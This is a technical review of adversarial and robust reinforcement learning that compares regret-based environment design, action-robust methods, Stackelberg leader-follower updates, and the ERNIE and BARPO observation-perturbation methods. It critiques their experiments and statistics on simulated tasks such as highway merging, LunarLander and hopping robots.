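*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that PAIRED often performs worse than its theory suggests. The adversary must set more than 169 parameters in a maze before it receives any reward, and both of the agents it learns from keep changing. Its designs often narrow to a few types. In a car-racing task, the protagonist fell behind the antagonist early and never caught up. The adversary could then earn regret from increasingly simple tracks, and after five million steps the protagonist still could not drive around a simple round track. An entropy bonus widened the range of designs, and training the protagonist to imitate the antagonist helped it catch up. With such changes, PAIRED matched or beat the leading methods of the time.

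The protagonist could not learn from these tracks, even though they were easy, unlike an unsolvable task, and the regret was real. A high oracle return shows that some policy can do the task, but it does not guarantee that the protagonist's next gradient steps will bring it closer to doing so.

An adversary that maximises regret can also stop the agent from improving, even with perfect optimisation. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) call this regret stagnation in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*. In their example, two T-shaped mazes look identical to the agent but have the goal on opposite sides. The agent's reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for missing it, so an agent that has to guess averages 0 and its regret is 1 in each maze. In ordinary mazes, where the agent could still improve, regret is at most 0.9. The adversary therefore keeps choosing the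 T-shaped mazes, from which the agent has nothing more to learn. To solve this, Beukman and colleagues fix the agent's behaviour in the highest-regret mazes, then minimise the maximum regret over the rest, and repeat this until they have covered every maze.

The same problem could arise in robust control. The oracle agent trains in one environment at a time and can specialise in it, whereas the protagonist needs one policy for all of them. If the protagonist cannot tell from its observations how slippery the floor is, some of its regret comes from that missing information and will remain however long it trains.

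Many later methods avoid training a second agent by estimating regret from the protagonist's own episodes. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested two common estimates and found that they tracked how often the agent succeeded, not its regret, so training kept returning to levels the agent had already mastered. Regret worked well as an objective where they could compute it exactly, so the fault was in the estimates. They proposed scoring each level by p(1 − p) instead, where p is the agent's success rate on that level. This score is highest at a 50% success rate and needs no oracle, but it is zero for both impossible levels and solvable ones that the agent has never solved.

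Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, developed a regret estimate that finds harder levels. Unsolvable levels can score highly if the learned value function behind the estimate is too optimistic, so they gave a score of zero to any level the agent had never solved. They also had the adversary build each level as the agent explored it, so that the adversary received rewards throughout the episode. Learned adversaries had tended to do worse than methods that replay the best of many random levels, but this adversary matched or beat those methods in small environments and did much better in large ones.

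### Limiting the disturbance directly

The older way to restrain an adversary is to cap its actions and keep the game zero-sum. Pinto and colleagues capped the size of the forces it could apply. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) lets the adversary add a disturbance to the protagonist's action and caps each component of that disturbance.

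*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) instead mixes the two players' actions, with m as the adversary's share of control. In the probabilistic version, the adversary's action replaces the protagonist's with probability m, like an occasional shove. In the noisy version, the robot always carries out (1 − m) times the protagonist's action plus m times the adversary's, which is more like carrying an unexpected weight. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) treats the probabilistic version as a set of possible errors in carrying out the policy, with m as an upper limit.

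The choice between the two versions affects whether the order of moves matters. Tessler and colleagues proved that in the probabilistic version the max-min and min-max values are equal even if neither player randomises, so the protagonist loses nothing by moving first. In the noisy version the two values can differ for deterministic policies, and the protagonist may need to randomise. These results cover all possible policies, so the two values could still differ when the policies are limited to those a particular neural network can represent.

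On the hopping robot, the probabilistic version did best with m between 0.1 and 0.15, while the noisy version showed no clear pattern. With the settings chosen on the hopper, the probabilistic version did worse than ordinary training at balancing a pole, possibly because the adversary was too strong for that task. Giving the adversary more updates than the protagonist also lowered performance. The cause is unclear because the protagonist received fewer updates in that test, but undertraining the adversary may help keep zero-sum training workable.

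A single fixed cap on disturbances doesn't suit every situation. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a narrow bridge, where a disturbance that would be harmless on open ground makes crossing impossible. If the cap is low enough for the bridge, the agent learns little elsewhere. They instead require that, under every disturbance, the agent can still achieve a return at least a chosen fraction of the way from the worst-case return to the undisturbed one. With a fraction of 0.6, a worst-case return of 0 and an undisturbed return of 10, a policy adapted to the disturbance must still be able to earn 6. In the three-environment example, this rule would exclude the unsolvable environment, and an ordinary zero-sum adversary would then pick the hard one.

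This puts the oracle's return into a constraint instead of the payoff, so no weight is needed to balance the two returns. Improvement by the protagonist also cannot make an unsolvable environment attractive to the adversary again. The method still needs an estimate of what is achievable, which Schott and colleagues take from a reference policy that lags behind the protagonist. In a simulated running task with disturbed observations, a share of 0.6 gave higher returns than training with a fixed or randomly drawn disturbance size, whether or not disturbances were present at test time. Each setting was run with only three seeds.

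### The costs of the oracle

An oracle that has not learned an environment makes it look unsolvable. If the oracle in the three-environment example earns 2 instead of 10 in the hard environment, that environment's score at α = 0.5 falls from 4 to 0. The adversary then chooses the easy environment, which scores 0.5, and the protagonist no longer trains in the environment it could learn most from. Huang and colleagues train the oracle only to a local optimum, so its return may well understate what is achievable in hard environments.

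PAIRED can also overestimate regret, because it subtracts the protagonist's average return from the return of the antagonist's best episode. Suppose both agents have the same policy and each episode returns 0 or 10 with equal probability. The best of four antagonist episodes averages about 9.4 and the protagonist averages 5, so the estimated regret is 4.4 when the true difference is zero. This rewards the adversary for making outcomes random. Dennis and colleagues nevertheless found that using the best episode made the adversary's reward less noisy.

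In a zero-sum game, both players can learn from one batch of episodes per iteration. The oracle also needs its own batch, and if it then trains for five more updates, each on a fresh batch, an iteration uses seven batches instead of one. Comparing the methods by iteration count therefore favours the one with the oracle.

The last drawback of having the adversary maximise regret is that the worst-case guarantee is lost. At an exact solution of the zero-sum game, the protagonist's return against the adversary is the lowest it can get under any permitted disturbance. With a regret-maximising adversary, it can do worse. Policy P earned 6 against its adversary but would earn only 1 in environment Y. The adversary's choice instead guarantees that P never falls more than 4 points short of the best achievable return. This is the wrong guarantee for a robot that must not fall in any permitted condition,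 and it would be safer to keep the zero-sum payoff and restrict the set of disturbances.

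## Experiments with adversaries that disturb the environment

Huang and colleagues tested their leader-follower method on two simulated tasks, merging onto a highway and landing a spacecraft whose controls respond late. For each method, they trained five policies from different random seeds and scored each policy over 48 episodes. The policies were small networks with two hidden layers.

The experiments compared the proposed method with training without an adversary and with three existing adversarial training methods: gradient descent-ascent, in which the protagonist and adversary alternate single updates; LOLA, which accounts for one anticipated update by the opponent; and the maximin operator, which gives the adversary three updates for each of the protagonist's.

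### Merging onto a highway

In the first task, the protagonist drives a car that must merge from a ramp onto the main road before the ramp ends, without a collision. Another car is confined to the middle lane. At every time step, the adversary sets this car's aggressiveness, which determines how hard it accelerates.

Huang and colleagues trained three groups of protagonists: one with the maximin operator against a zero-sum adversary, one with Stackelberg Policy Gradient against an adversary that maximised regret (α = 0.5), and one without an adversary.

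After about 20 iterations, the zero-sum adversary had learned to block the main lane before the protagonist could enter it, so the protagonist could only hit the end of the ramp. Its reward fell to the lowest possible value and stayed there for the rest of training. Huang and colleagues measured this reward with the adversary switched off, so the protagonist could no longer merge even without interference.

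With the regret-maximising adversary, protagonists learned to enter the middle lane and then move immediately to the leftmost one, out of the other car's way. They also did much better than the other two groups when Huang and colleagues fixed the aggressiveness at levels from 0 to 10, and their results varied less. Protagonists trained without an adversary learned quickly and steadily, but they never encountered a car that might hit them and did not learn to avoid one.

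This comparison changes the adversary's payoff, the protagonist's update rule and the adversary's speed all at once. The zero-sum adversary had made about 60 updates by the protagonist's twentieth. The payoff is the most likely cause of the difference, because the failed protagonist's reward dropped and stayed low, as one would expect if the task had become impossible. In a cycle, the reward would have risen and fallen. Dennis and colleagues had already prevented the same kind of collapse on a hopping robot by using a regret payoff without a leader.

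The maximin operator is also a rough leader-follower method, because a faster adversary can replace the correction term in a zero-sum game. The adversary is only modestly faster here, with three updates for each one the agent makes, but this moves training towards the leader-follower solution, which in this task was a blocked road.

### Landing with delayed controls

The second task uses LunarLander, a simple video-game simulation in which the protagonist fires a main engine or one of two side engines, or turns all of them off. At each time step during training, the adversary chooses to delay these commands by 0 to 10 steps. In the tests, the delay is constant within each episode.

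Huang and colleagues report results for delays of up to four steps, because every method scored poorly beyond that. Their method outperformed the baselines, mainly at delays of zero to three steps. Since it was already ahead with no delay, part of its advantage doesn't come from handling delay better.

They also varied α, the weight that the adversary puts on harming the protagonist, and used the leader's update throughout.

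| Weight α | Protagonist's behaviour in the delay tests |
|---|---|
| 0 | Not robust to delay |
| 0.4 | Robust |
| 0.5 | Robust |
| 0.6 | Too cautious |
| 1 | Too cautious |
| Automatic | About as good as 0.4 and 0.5 |

The adversary's objective explains the result at α = 0. The adversary is rewarded when the oracle agent does well, which favors short delays, so the protagonist gets little practice with long ones.

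The change between α = 0.5 and α = 0.6 is more surprising, because the two adversaries have almost the same objective. LunarLander's scoring may explain it. The game deducts points for a crash, and any α above 0.5 rewards the adversary when both agents get the same negative return. Delays so long that even the oracle agent crashes therefore increase the adversary's reward at 0.6 but reduce it at 0.4.

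Capping the delay might achieve the same thing more simply. The adversary could choose delays of up to 10 steps, but no method performed well when the delay exceeded four. A zero-sum adversary limited to four-step delays would be a useful baseline, because it would show whether the regret payoff does anything more than keep the adversary from choosing delays too long to handle.

### Separating the payoff from the update rule

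In another LunarLander experiment, Huang and colleagues held the payoff at α = 0.5 and changed only the learning algorithm. Stackelberg Policy Gradient trained more steadily than either gradient descent-ascent or the maximin operator, and its performance varied much less. The earlier run at α = 1 used the leader's update in a nearly zero-sum game. Together, the LunarLander runs cover all four combinations of payoff and update rule.

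| | Zero-sum payoff | Regret payoff (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary updates** | Lower returns than the full method | Less steady training, more variable performance |
| **Leader's update** | Too cautious | Steadier training, robust to short delays |

In the zero-sum game, a protagonist trained with the leader's update anticipated a purely hostile adversary and was still too cautious, as theory predicts. Changing the payoff was therefore necessary in this task. Once the payoff had changed, the leader's update made training steadier.

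With five seeds, it is hard to say how much steadier one method is than the other, because a standard deviation estimated from five runs is very imprecise. If the scores are normally distributed, one method's standard deviation has to be about three times the other's for the difference to be significant at the 5% level in a conventional test. Evaluating each policy over 48 episodes makes its score more reliable but does not increase the number of training runs.

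Steadier returns are also only indirect evidence that cycling has stopped. In a general-sum game like this one, a leader's returns might vary less because the players stop cycling, or because the leader settles on a different solution that is easier to learn. Recording the adversary's preferred delays throughout training would help distinguish the two explanations. If the leader's update stops the cycling, the adversary should return repeatedly to the same delays under ordinary updates but not under the leader's update.

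The maximin operator is a useful comparison because it tests a faster adversary, but Huang and colleagues tried only one ratio of updates. They tested LOLA only with the zero-sum payoff, so it is unclear whether the matrix of second derivatives was needed at α = 0.5 or whether anticipating one gradient step would have worked as well.

In the fixed-delay tests at α = 0.5, the protagonist was robust across the short delays. The results do not support the worry that a leader might deliberately do badly in an easy environment to keep a regret-maximising adversary there, because such a policy should show weaknesses when someone else chooses the environment.

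### Two carts joined by a spring

*Stackelberg Games for Learning Emergent Behaviors During Competitive Autocurricula* reports a second set of experiments, all with zero-sum payoffs. Its algorithm, Stackelberg MADDPG, adds the leader's correction term to MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), in which each player has its own policy and both learn from a shared critic. The baseline is ordinary MADDPG, which updates the two policies simultaneously, so the two algorithms differ only in the leader's gradient.

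In the first experiment, a spring joins two carts, and each player balances a pole on its own cart. Neither player scores while both poles stand. When one pole falls, the player balancing it loses a point per time step and the other player gains one, until the second pole falls or the game reaches 1,000 steps.

The researchers trained four pairs of players with each algorithm. Each first player then played 20 games against every second player trained with the same algorithm, for a total of 320 games per algorithm. A positive score means the first player won. Under Stackelberg MADDPG, the first player was the leader.

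| Training | Average score | Worst score for the first player | Best score for the first player |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG, equal force | 49.8 | −877 | 920 |
| Stackelberg MADDPG, equal force | 135 | −87 | Not given |
| Stackelberg MADDPG, first player at 30% force | 4.57 | −852 | 751 |

Players trained with ordinary MADDPG pushed and pulled each other through the spring but usually failed to knock over the other's pole. Leaders learned to drag the other cart out of the frame. When the first player had only 30% of its opponent's force, it clearly lost under ordinary training but was about even with its opponent when it was the leader.

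The averages cover 320 games but only four players on each side, which makes them less reliable than they would be with more players. In the equal-force game with ordinary MADDPG, the two players had the same abilities and training, so the average score should be near zero. It was 49.8, which gives an idea of how far chance can move these results. The difference in the worst scores, −87 against −877, is more convincing.

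It is less clear what the leader gained, because leaders played only followers trained under the same algorithm, and a high score could mean a strong leader or a weak follower. There is a theoretical reason to suspect that the follower was weak, since the leader in a zero-sum game earns no more than it would at a Nash equilibrium if the follower responds optimally. Matches between leaders and the second players from ordinary MADDPG would have distinguished between these explanations.

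### A hopper under adversarial forces

The second experiment is closer to robust control. The protagonist controls a one-legged hopper, and the adversary pushes on its foot. The researchers trained 20 pairs with each method and played 10 games with each pair. They also tested the protagonists without adversaries, both with random forces of up to 0.1 or 10 newtons and with no force.

To test whether a faster adversary could replace the correction term, they trained more hoppers with two versions of PPO. One gave both players the same number of updates, and the other gave the adversary ten times as many. The table gives average scores.

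| Test | MADDPG | Stackelberg MADDPG | PPO | PPO with faster adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own training adversary | 1,601.6 | 5,113.6 | 473.6 | 521.8 |
| No disturbance | 2,436.8 | 5,415.2 | 495.7 | 510.0 |
| Random force, up to 0.1 N | 2,423.6 | 5,463.3 | 486.0 | 530.9 |
| Random force, up to 10 N | 1,991.2 | 4,928.3 | 474.3 | 540.1 |

The leading hopper scored 3.2 times as much against its own adversary as the ordinary one did. *Stackelberg Games for Learning Emergent Behaviors During Competitive Autocurricula* calls this a 319.3% improvement, but the correct figure is about 219%. Its appendix also gives MADDPG's score in this test as 3,333.0, which the main results list as the standard deviation for Stackelberg MADDPG. All four differences between the MADDPG versions were statistically significant, but none of the differences between the PPO versions were.

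With no disturbance, the two MADDPG versions differ by nearly 3,000 points. That is about three standard errors even if only the 20 training runs count as independent, which is too large a gap to attribute to a few lucky seeds. But results varied widely within each method, and the leading hoppers' standard deviation was about 3,700 points.

Most of the gap between the two hoppers was present without any disturbance, when the leading hopper scored 2.2 times as high as the ordinary one. Random forces of up to 10 newtons lowered the leading hopper's score by 487 points and the ordinary hopper's by 446. The leading hopper lost a smaller share of its undisturbed score, 9% against 18%, but the leader's update mainly improved the hopper's overall performance rather than its robustness.

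Only the games against training adversaries suggest more than that. In those games, the ordinary hopper scored 34% lower than it did without disturbances, and the leading hopper scored 6% lower. But each hopper faced the adversary it had trained with, so the two adversaries may have differed in strength.

It is also unclear how the correction term could have had such a large effect. The adversary's force limit in training was 0.001 newtons, about the weight of a tenth of a gram, and the damping constant was 5,000, which usually makes the correction very small. The experiment did not include a hopper trained without an adversary, so it cannot show whether either adversary helped. The researchers chose the damping constant by trying a range of values, an extra round of tuning that ordinary MADDPG did not need. If they judged those values on the same seeds they used for the final comparison,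 the leader's advantage would be somewhat inflated.

#### The faster adversary as a substitute

The researchers conclude that the total gradient creates a leader's advantage more effectively than extra adversary updates, which required a similar amount of computation and raised PPO's score against the training adversary by about 10%. But they tested the total gradient on MADDPG and the extra updates on PPO. PPO's hoppers scored only about 500 points in every condition, and a hopper that falls over early can't benefit much from a better adversary. Comparing the two approaches would require giving the adversary in ordinary MADDPG ten updates per protagonist update.

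The researchers used two algorithms because they considered the total gradient infeasible for PPO, where the players estimate their values separately. In earlier work they mention, the approximation did better when the follower took 25 times as many steps as the leader. The PPO result is therefore weak evidence about how well a fast adversary can work.

### Fencing

The third experiment is a fencing game between two simulated robots with seven joints each. The attacker earns one point for placing its sword in a target area and loses ten if its sword touches the protector's sword there. The attacker gains ten points if the protector keeps its own sword in the area for more than two seconds.

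The researchers compared ordinary MADDPG with six Stackelberg settings, in which either the attacker or the protector led and the damping constant was 50, 500 or 1,000. They trained ten attackers in each of the seven settings, starting from the same pair of pre-trained policies. Each attacker then played 100 games against a hand-written protector that was not used in training. Fencing is therefore a better test than the coupled carts, where every opponent came from the same kind of training.

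The two best attackers trained as leaders, one with a damping constant of 500 and the other with 50. They learned to lure the protector into an awkward arm position and strike while it was recovering. The five best attackers all came from the four settings in which the protector did not lead.

These results are suggestive, but they concern only the best few of 70 attackers. If the settings made no difference, the top two would both be leaders 18% of the time, and the top five would all come from those four settings about 5% of the time. In every setting, many attackers settled on cautious play, attacking rarely and scoring near zero. Some of the more aggressive leaders did badly. The leader's update may occasionally help find an unusual strategy, but there is little sign that it improves a typical run.

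Training was not smooth either. Scores fluctuated strongly in the middle of training before the players settled, even though the Stackelberg settings included anticipation.

### Leaders against unfamiliar opponents

*Stackelberg Policy Gradient* (Vu, Alumbaugh et al., 2022) addresses the question left open by the coupled-cart experiments. The study used policy gradient to train leaders, followers and simultaneous players in zero-sum and general-sum games, then matched them against one another in a tournament. During training, leaders did better than simultaneous players with the same settings. In the tournament, leaders and followers performed about as well as simultaneous players.

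A leader's training score thus depends partly on the particular follower it trained with. The leader's correction term predicts how that follower will respond, which doesn't help against an opponent whose policy is already fixed. Robust control is more like the tournament than the training, because the finished policy faces disturbances that were not trained alongside it. Results against the training adversary, such as the hopper's 5,113.6, should therefore count for less than results under outside disturbances.

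The hopper's advantage did carry over to random forces, and Huang and colleagues' protagonists did well at fixed delays. These results don't contradict Vu and colleagues. Anticipating the follower can produce a policy that is better in general, as it seems to have done for the hopper, but a leader's success against its own follower is poor evidence of such a policy.

Independent replications would help settle the matter. Lillian Ratliff co-authored the tournament study, Stackelberg MADDPG and the convergence proofs by Fiez and colleagues. Huang and colleagues belong to a different group, but their comparison of update rules covers one task. No independent group appears to have repeated either the LunarLander or the hopper comparison.

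### Baselines with equal computation

Stackelberg MADDPG takes about twice as long to train as ordinary MADDPG, so a fair baseline should have twice the training time. That would be enough to train two ordinary hoppers and keep the better one. Based on the average and standard deviation for undisturbed hopping, this would raise the ordinary score from 2,437 to at most about 3,750, still well below the leader's 5,415. Training each hopper for longer might close the gap.

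The LunarLander comparison of the three update rules at α = 0.5 is fairer in one respect, because all three trained against an adversary that needed an oracle agent. The oracle's extra episodes matter only in comparisons with zero-sum training.

Recent methods that stabilize adversarial training without a leader would also be stronger baselines than the ones in these experiments. Wu and colleagues plotted the protagonist's return as its adversary improved, on four running, standing and balancing tasks. Their method's return rose steadily, while other methods' returns often fluctuated or grew slowly. *UACER* averages over several critics and tunes the adversary's maximum force separately for each of four tasks, to stop the policy from collapsing.

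*Taming the Adversary* rewards the adversary for the harm it does relative to the size of its disturbances, so a larger push must do proportionally more damage to earn the same reward. In tests on two cart-pole tasks, this helped mainly in the one where episodes end early after a failure. That fits the highway experiment, where restraining the adversary mattered most because an unrestrained one could leave the protagonist no chance of success.

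The adversary can also be too weak. *Keep on Going* (2025), which trains walking controllers for humanoid robots, argues that an adversary in a zero-sum game may stop improving, after which the controller overfits to its attacks. The paper therefore rewards the adversary for causing safety failures as well as for lowering the controller's return. This makes the game general-sum, as in Huang and colleagues' work, but they changed the payoff to restrain the adversary rather than strengthen it. Neither payoff is likely to suit every task, and a comparison of update rules should cover both adversaries that are too strong and adversaries that are too weak.

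### Larger networks

The leader's gradient has since worked in a larger, transformer-based system that has no adversary. *Efficient Morphology-Control Co-Design via Stackelberg Proximal Policy Optimization* trains one policy, the leader, to design a robot's body and another to control it. The method builds on BodyGen, an existing system that trains both policies with PPO, and changes only the designer's gradient.

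With seven seeds per task, the new method scored 20.66% higher than the strongest baseline on average, and 32.02% higher on the difficult three-dimensional tasks. It also shows that a form of the total gradient is feasible for PPO after all. On a stair-climbing task, the method worked well with damping constants from 0.5 to 10 and worse with no damping or with the ordinary gradient. These constants are far smaller than the 5,000 used for the hopper, but differences in the scale of the rewards and matrices make the values hard to compare.

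The researchers replaced the follower's matrix of second derivatives with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the follower's action probabilities change with its parameters and never has negative eigenvalues. This raised the score on the stair-climbing task from about 2,500 to 6,000. The replacement could also be useful in robust training.

The published formula subtracts the correction term, which is right for the original matrix because its eigenvalues are negative near the follower's best response. The Fisher matrix has positive eigenvalues, so a version of the formula that uses it should add the term instead.

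These results show that the leader's gradient can scale, but they provide little evidence about cycling. The designer and the controller are both rewarded when the robot performs well, whereas an adversary is rewarded when the protagonist fails. Anticipating a cooperative partner is probably easier than anticipating an opponent, and mistakes do less harm.

### Freshly trained test adversaries

Fixed delays and random forces are mild tests of a method meant to withstand the worst case. A stricter test would freeze the finished policy and train new adversaries against it. This would also remove the doubt about the hopper results, because the ordinary and leader hoppers would face adversaries trained equally hard against them.

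In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) tested policies against adversaries that alter what the policy observes instead of pushing the robot. None of the policies was trained as a Stackelberg leader. For each training method and task, they trained 2,328 attackers, varying the attack algorithm and its settings, and scored each one over 1,000 episodes. Earlier studies had used between 30 and 216 attackers.

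One policy for a two-legged walker scored 6,129 without an attack but only 401 under the most damaging of three kinds of attack. Another policy scored lower without an attack, at 5,585, but still scored 4,644 under the attack that lowered its score most.

Training the full set of attackers took about 1,382 hours of processor time per method and task, or roughly 36 minutes per attacker. Leader-follower studies would need far fewer attackers. If force adversaries take a similar time to train, 20 new ones for each of the 40 MADDPG and Stackelberg MADDPG hoppers would take about 475 processor-hours, or about 15 hours on one 32-core machine.

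## Experiments with adversaries that perturb what the policy observes

In the experiments described so far, the adversary was a second network that disturbed the protagonist's environment. An adversary can instead alter what the policy observes, as a faulty sensor might. The follower can then be a small vector δ, added to an observation o, rather than a learner. The training program computes δ with a few steps of gradient ascent and then discards it.

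### A follower without memory

This follower makes the leader's gradient much easier to compute. If the follower aims to change the policy's output, differentiating the policy network shows exactly how δ affects that output and how δ shifts when θ changes, without scores from sampled episodes or an inverse matrix.

The follower also always responds to the protagonist's current policy, because the program recomputes each δ whenever θ changes. Training can still be unstable, because a small change in θ may switch the most damaging perturbation to a different direction, which abruptly changes the protagonist's gradient.

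### Differentiating through the ascent steps

Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, applied this idea to teams of cooperating agents. Their method, ERNIE, penalises a policy for reacting strongly to small changes in its observations. The penalty at observation o is

R(θ) = max over δ of D(π(o + δ), π(o)), with the size of δ at most ε,

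where π(o) is the policy's output and D measures the difference between two outputs. For policies that output probabilities, D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The protagonist maximises its ordinary return minus w times the average penalty, where w is a fixed weight.

Bukharin and colleagues support the penalty theoretically by proving a bound on how much perturbed observations can change the return. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, and a perturbation of size ε shifts the action probabilities by at most Lε in total, the return changes by at most 2Lε/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99, this is 20,000Lε. Returns can never differ by more than 200, so the bound is informative only when Lε is below 0.01. It is a reason to prefer smooth policies, but it guarantees little for a typical policy.

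To approximate the worst δ, ERNIE takes K steps of gradient ascent:

δᵏ⁺¹ = δᵏ + η ∂D/∂δ.

The starting point cannot be δ = 0, where the divergence is at its minimum and the ascent has no slope to follow. In ordinary adversarial training, the protagonist would now treat the final perturbation δᴷ as a constant. ERNIE treats it as a function of θ and differentiates through all K steps, a technique called unrolling:

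dR/dθ = ∂R/∂θ + (dδᴷ/dθ)ᵀ ∂R/∂δ.

The last part, the correction term, accounts for the follower's next K steps, whereas LOLA accounts for only one. Training on a small navigation task took 62% longer than with the unpenalised algorithm and 44% less time than with M3DDPG, an existing robust method.

To illustrate the correction, suppose a policy with one parameter θ outputs θo, and D is the squared difference, so R = θ²δ². With θ = 1, η = 0.1 and a starting perturbation of 0.1, five ascent steps raise δ to about 0.25. The ordinary gradient of the penalty is then 0.12. The total gradient is 0.33 because it also accounts for the perturbation growing faster when θ is larger. If the perturbation is limited to 0.2, however, it still reaches that limit after any small change in θ, so the correction is zero.

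ERNIE's follower maximises the same penalty, R, that the protagonist is trained to reduce, so the two play a zero-sum game over R. The correction matters only because the follower's K steps stop short of an exact best response. In this example, the correction has the same effect as multiplying the weight w by 2.7, so a fair test of anticipation should tune w separately with and without the correction.

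### Traffic lights and particle games

In the main experiments, Bukharin and colleagues trained four agents to control the traffic lights on a two-by-two grid of junctions. They kept conditions fixed during training, then changed the car speeds, traffic flows or road network, or added noise to the observations. With QCOMBO, a method based on Q-learning, the penalised agents kept a steadier reward than unpenalised ones under these changes. Agents trained with random Gaussian perturbations coped with Gaussian noise but did poorly when the cars' speed changed.

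For the ablation, each version was trained from 10 initialisations and tested with changed speeds and with noisy observations. When the runs were ranked by reward, the best runs of every version did about equally well, but the worse runs differed. The version with the correction term did better than the version without it in both tests, as one would expect if anticipation made training more dependable. In the particle games, where simple agents navigate, communicate or chase one another in two dimensions, the version with the correction did at least as well in every setting.

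Results with COMA, a policy-gradient method, are less favourable. The table gives average rewards for both algorithms; values closer to zero are better. For the larger grids, the researchers copied the four trained agents to fill the extra junctions.

| Algorithm and test | No penalty | Penalty, no correction | Penalty with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| QCOMBO, 4 × 4 grid | −401.6 | −221.2 | −217.2 |
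| QCOMBO, 6 × 6 grid | −320.7 | −213.2 | −152.6 |
| COMA, training conditions | −94.0 | −83.1 | −78.4 |
| COMA, small observation noise | −108.1 | −84.7 | −86.4 |
| COMA, large observation noise | −113.2 | −101.4 | −102.5 |
| COMA, cars at 30 m/s | −108.5 | −91.7 | −91.7 |
| COMA, 4 × 4 grid | −384.2 | −369.4 | −394.1 |
| COMA, 6 × 6 grid | −330.6 | −319.2 | −337.3 |

In most rows, the penalty accounts for nearly all the improvement. The correction makes a large difference in one row, QCOMBO on the largest grid, where it adds 61 points and the standard deviations are 14 and 4. With COMA, the correction helps somewhat under training conditions and makes almost no difference under noise or changed speeds. On the larger grids, COMA with the correction does worse than COMA with no penalty, although the paper describes ERNIE as beating the baselines there.

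The ablation is thus evidence for anticipation with one algorithm and against it with another. It measures only final rewards, so it cannot show how the correction affected training before that point.

### Poor stationary points

Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, explain the trouble with adversarial training differently. They consider perturbations that never change which action is best. Under that restriction, a policy that is optimal without an adversary can also be optimal against the strongest one, so robustness need not reduce return, but in practice it reduces it substantially. They attribute this to gradient methods stopping at stationary points, where no small change improves the policy, and to the strongest adversary creating more poor stationary points.

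An adversary lowers the return of every policy, but it hurts fragile policies most. If fragile policies lie between a mediocre robust policy and a good robust one, their low returns under attack prevent gradient ascent from getting from the mediocre policy to the good one.

One example has two states and two actions, and the adversary can make either state look like the other. The best policy always takes the first action and has an average return of 1.03. Always taking the second action gives −0.65, and the worst policy gets −2.09. Without an adversary, a learner that starts from always taking the second action can improve by sometimes taking the first action in the second state. With the adversary swapping the two observations, the agent makes this change in the first state instead, where it lowers the return. Changing the policy in both states together also lowers the return at first,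 so the learner keeps its starting policy. In a simple problem of this kind, about a third of starting policies ended at a low-value point.

Making the policy the leader would not help here. Even a leader that anticipates the adversary's response perfectly ascends the worst-case return J(θ, r(θ)), and these points are local maxima of that function. The correction term can make the ascent more stable, but it cannot remove the local maxima.

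### A follower that maximises divergence

Their remedy, BARPO (bilevel adversarially robust policy optimisation), changes the follower's objective. The protagonist still maximises its return when it acts on perturbed observations, but the follower now picks the δ that maximises the KL divergence between the policy's outputs for the clean and the perturbed observation, rather than the δ that minimises the return. The resulting return can never be lower than under the strongest adversary, so the valleys are shallower.

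Li and colleagues justify this choice with a theorem. If an adversary lowers the return by gradient steps, and its perturbation changes the policy's output only slightly, the return falls by at least a constant times the KL divergence. The theorem concerns perturbations chosen to reduce the return, so it doesn't show that a perturbation chosen to maximise divergence lowers the return much. In a state where every action is equally good, for example, the follower can change the policy's output completely without lowering the return.

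They compared training methods on four simulated robots, all with PPO as the base algorithm. For each method they trained 17 agents and attacked them in four ways:

- random noise
- perturbations guided by the agent's own value estimates
- perturbations that maximise the change in the policy's output
- perturbations guided by a separately learned, more robust value estimate

They picked the median agent from these results and tested only that agent against two attacks that require more compute. Each attack trains a new adversary against the finished policy. The hopper and LunarLander studies lacked this kind of test.

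Each cell below gives the median agent's return without an attack, then its return under the most damaging of the six attacks.

| Training | Hopper | Walker | Half-cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 3,081 / 79 | 4,662 / 336 | 5,048 / −213 | 5,381 / −3,107 |
| Worst-case adversary | 2,101 / 1,001 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 1,709 / 1,648 |
| BARPO without standard training | 3,675 / 1,037 | 4,287 / 3,473 | 3,619 / 3,337 | 3,647 / 2,659 |
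| BARPO with standard training | 3,684 / 1,340 | 4,732 / 2,699 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Worst-case training cut the undisturbed return by 32% to 72% compared with standard PPO. BARPO recovered much of this loss by changing the follower's objective. Without any added standard training, its undisturbed return was 75% to 156% higher than that of worst-case training, and its return under the most damaging attack was 4% to 209% higher.

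BARPO's smallest gain, on the hopper, is close to zero, and under one of the two trained attacks its hopper scored 41% lower than the one from worst-case training (1,060 against 1,799). The published standard deviations cover 50 episodes with the median agent, not the spread across the 17 training runs. Chance differences in which agent was the median probably don't explain the large gaps on the walker and the half-cheetah, but they could explain the gap on the hopper.

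#### What the comparison isolates

The experiments only approximate training against the strongest adversary. In the worst-case version, the adversary makes each action the robot took less likely if it turned out better than expected and more likely if it turned out worse. This is a noisy signal of what would reduce the return. The divergence depends on the policy's whole output and needs no estimate of the return, so part of BARPO's advantage may come from a cleaner signal rather than a gentler optimization landscape.

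In both methods, the follower perturbs the recorded observations only during policy updates, after the robot has collected its episodes. The protagonist therefore never practises recovering from the situations that a real disturbance would lead to.

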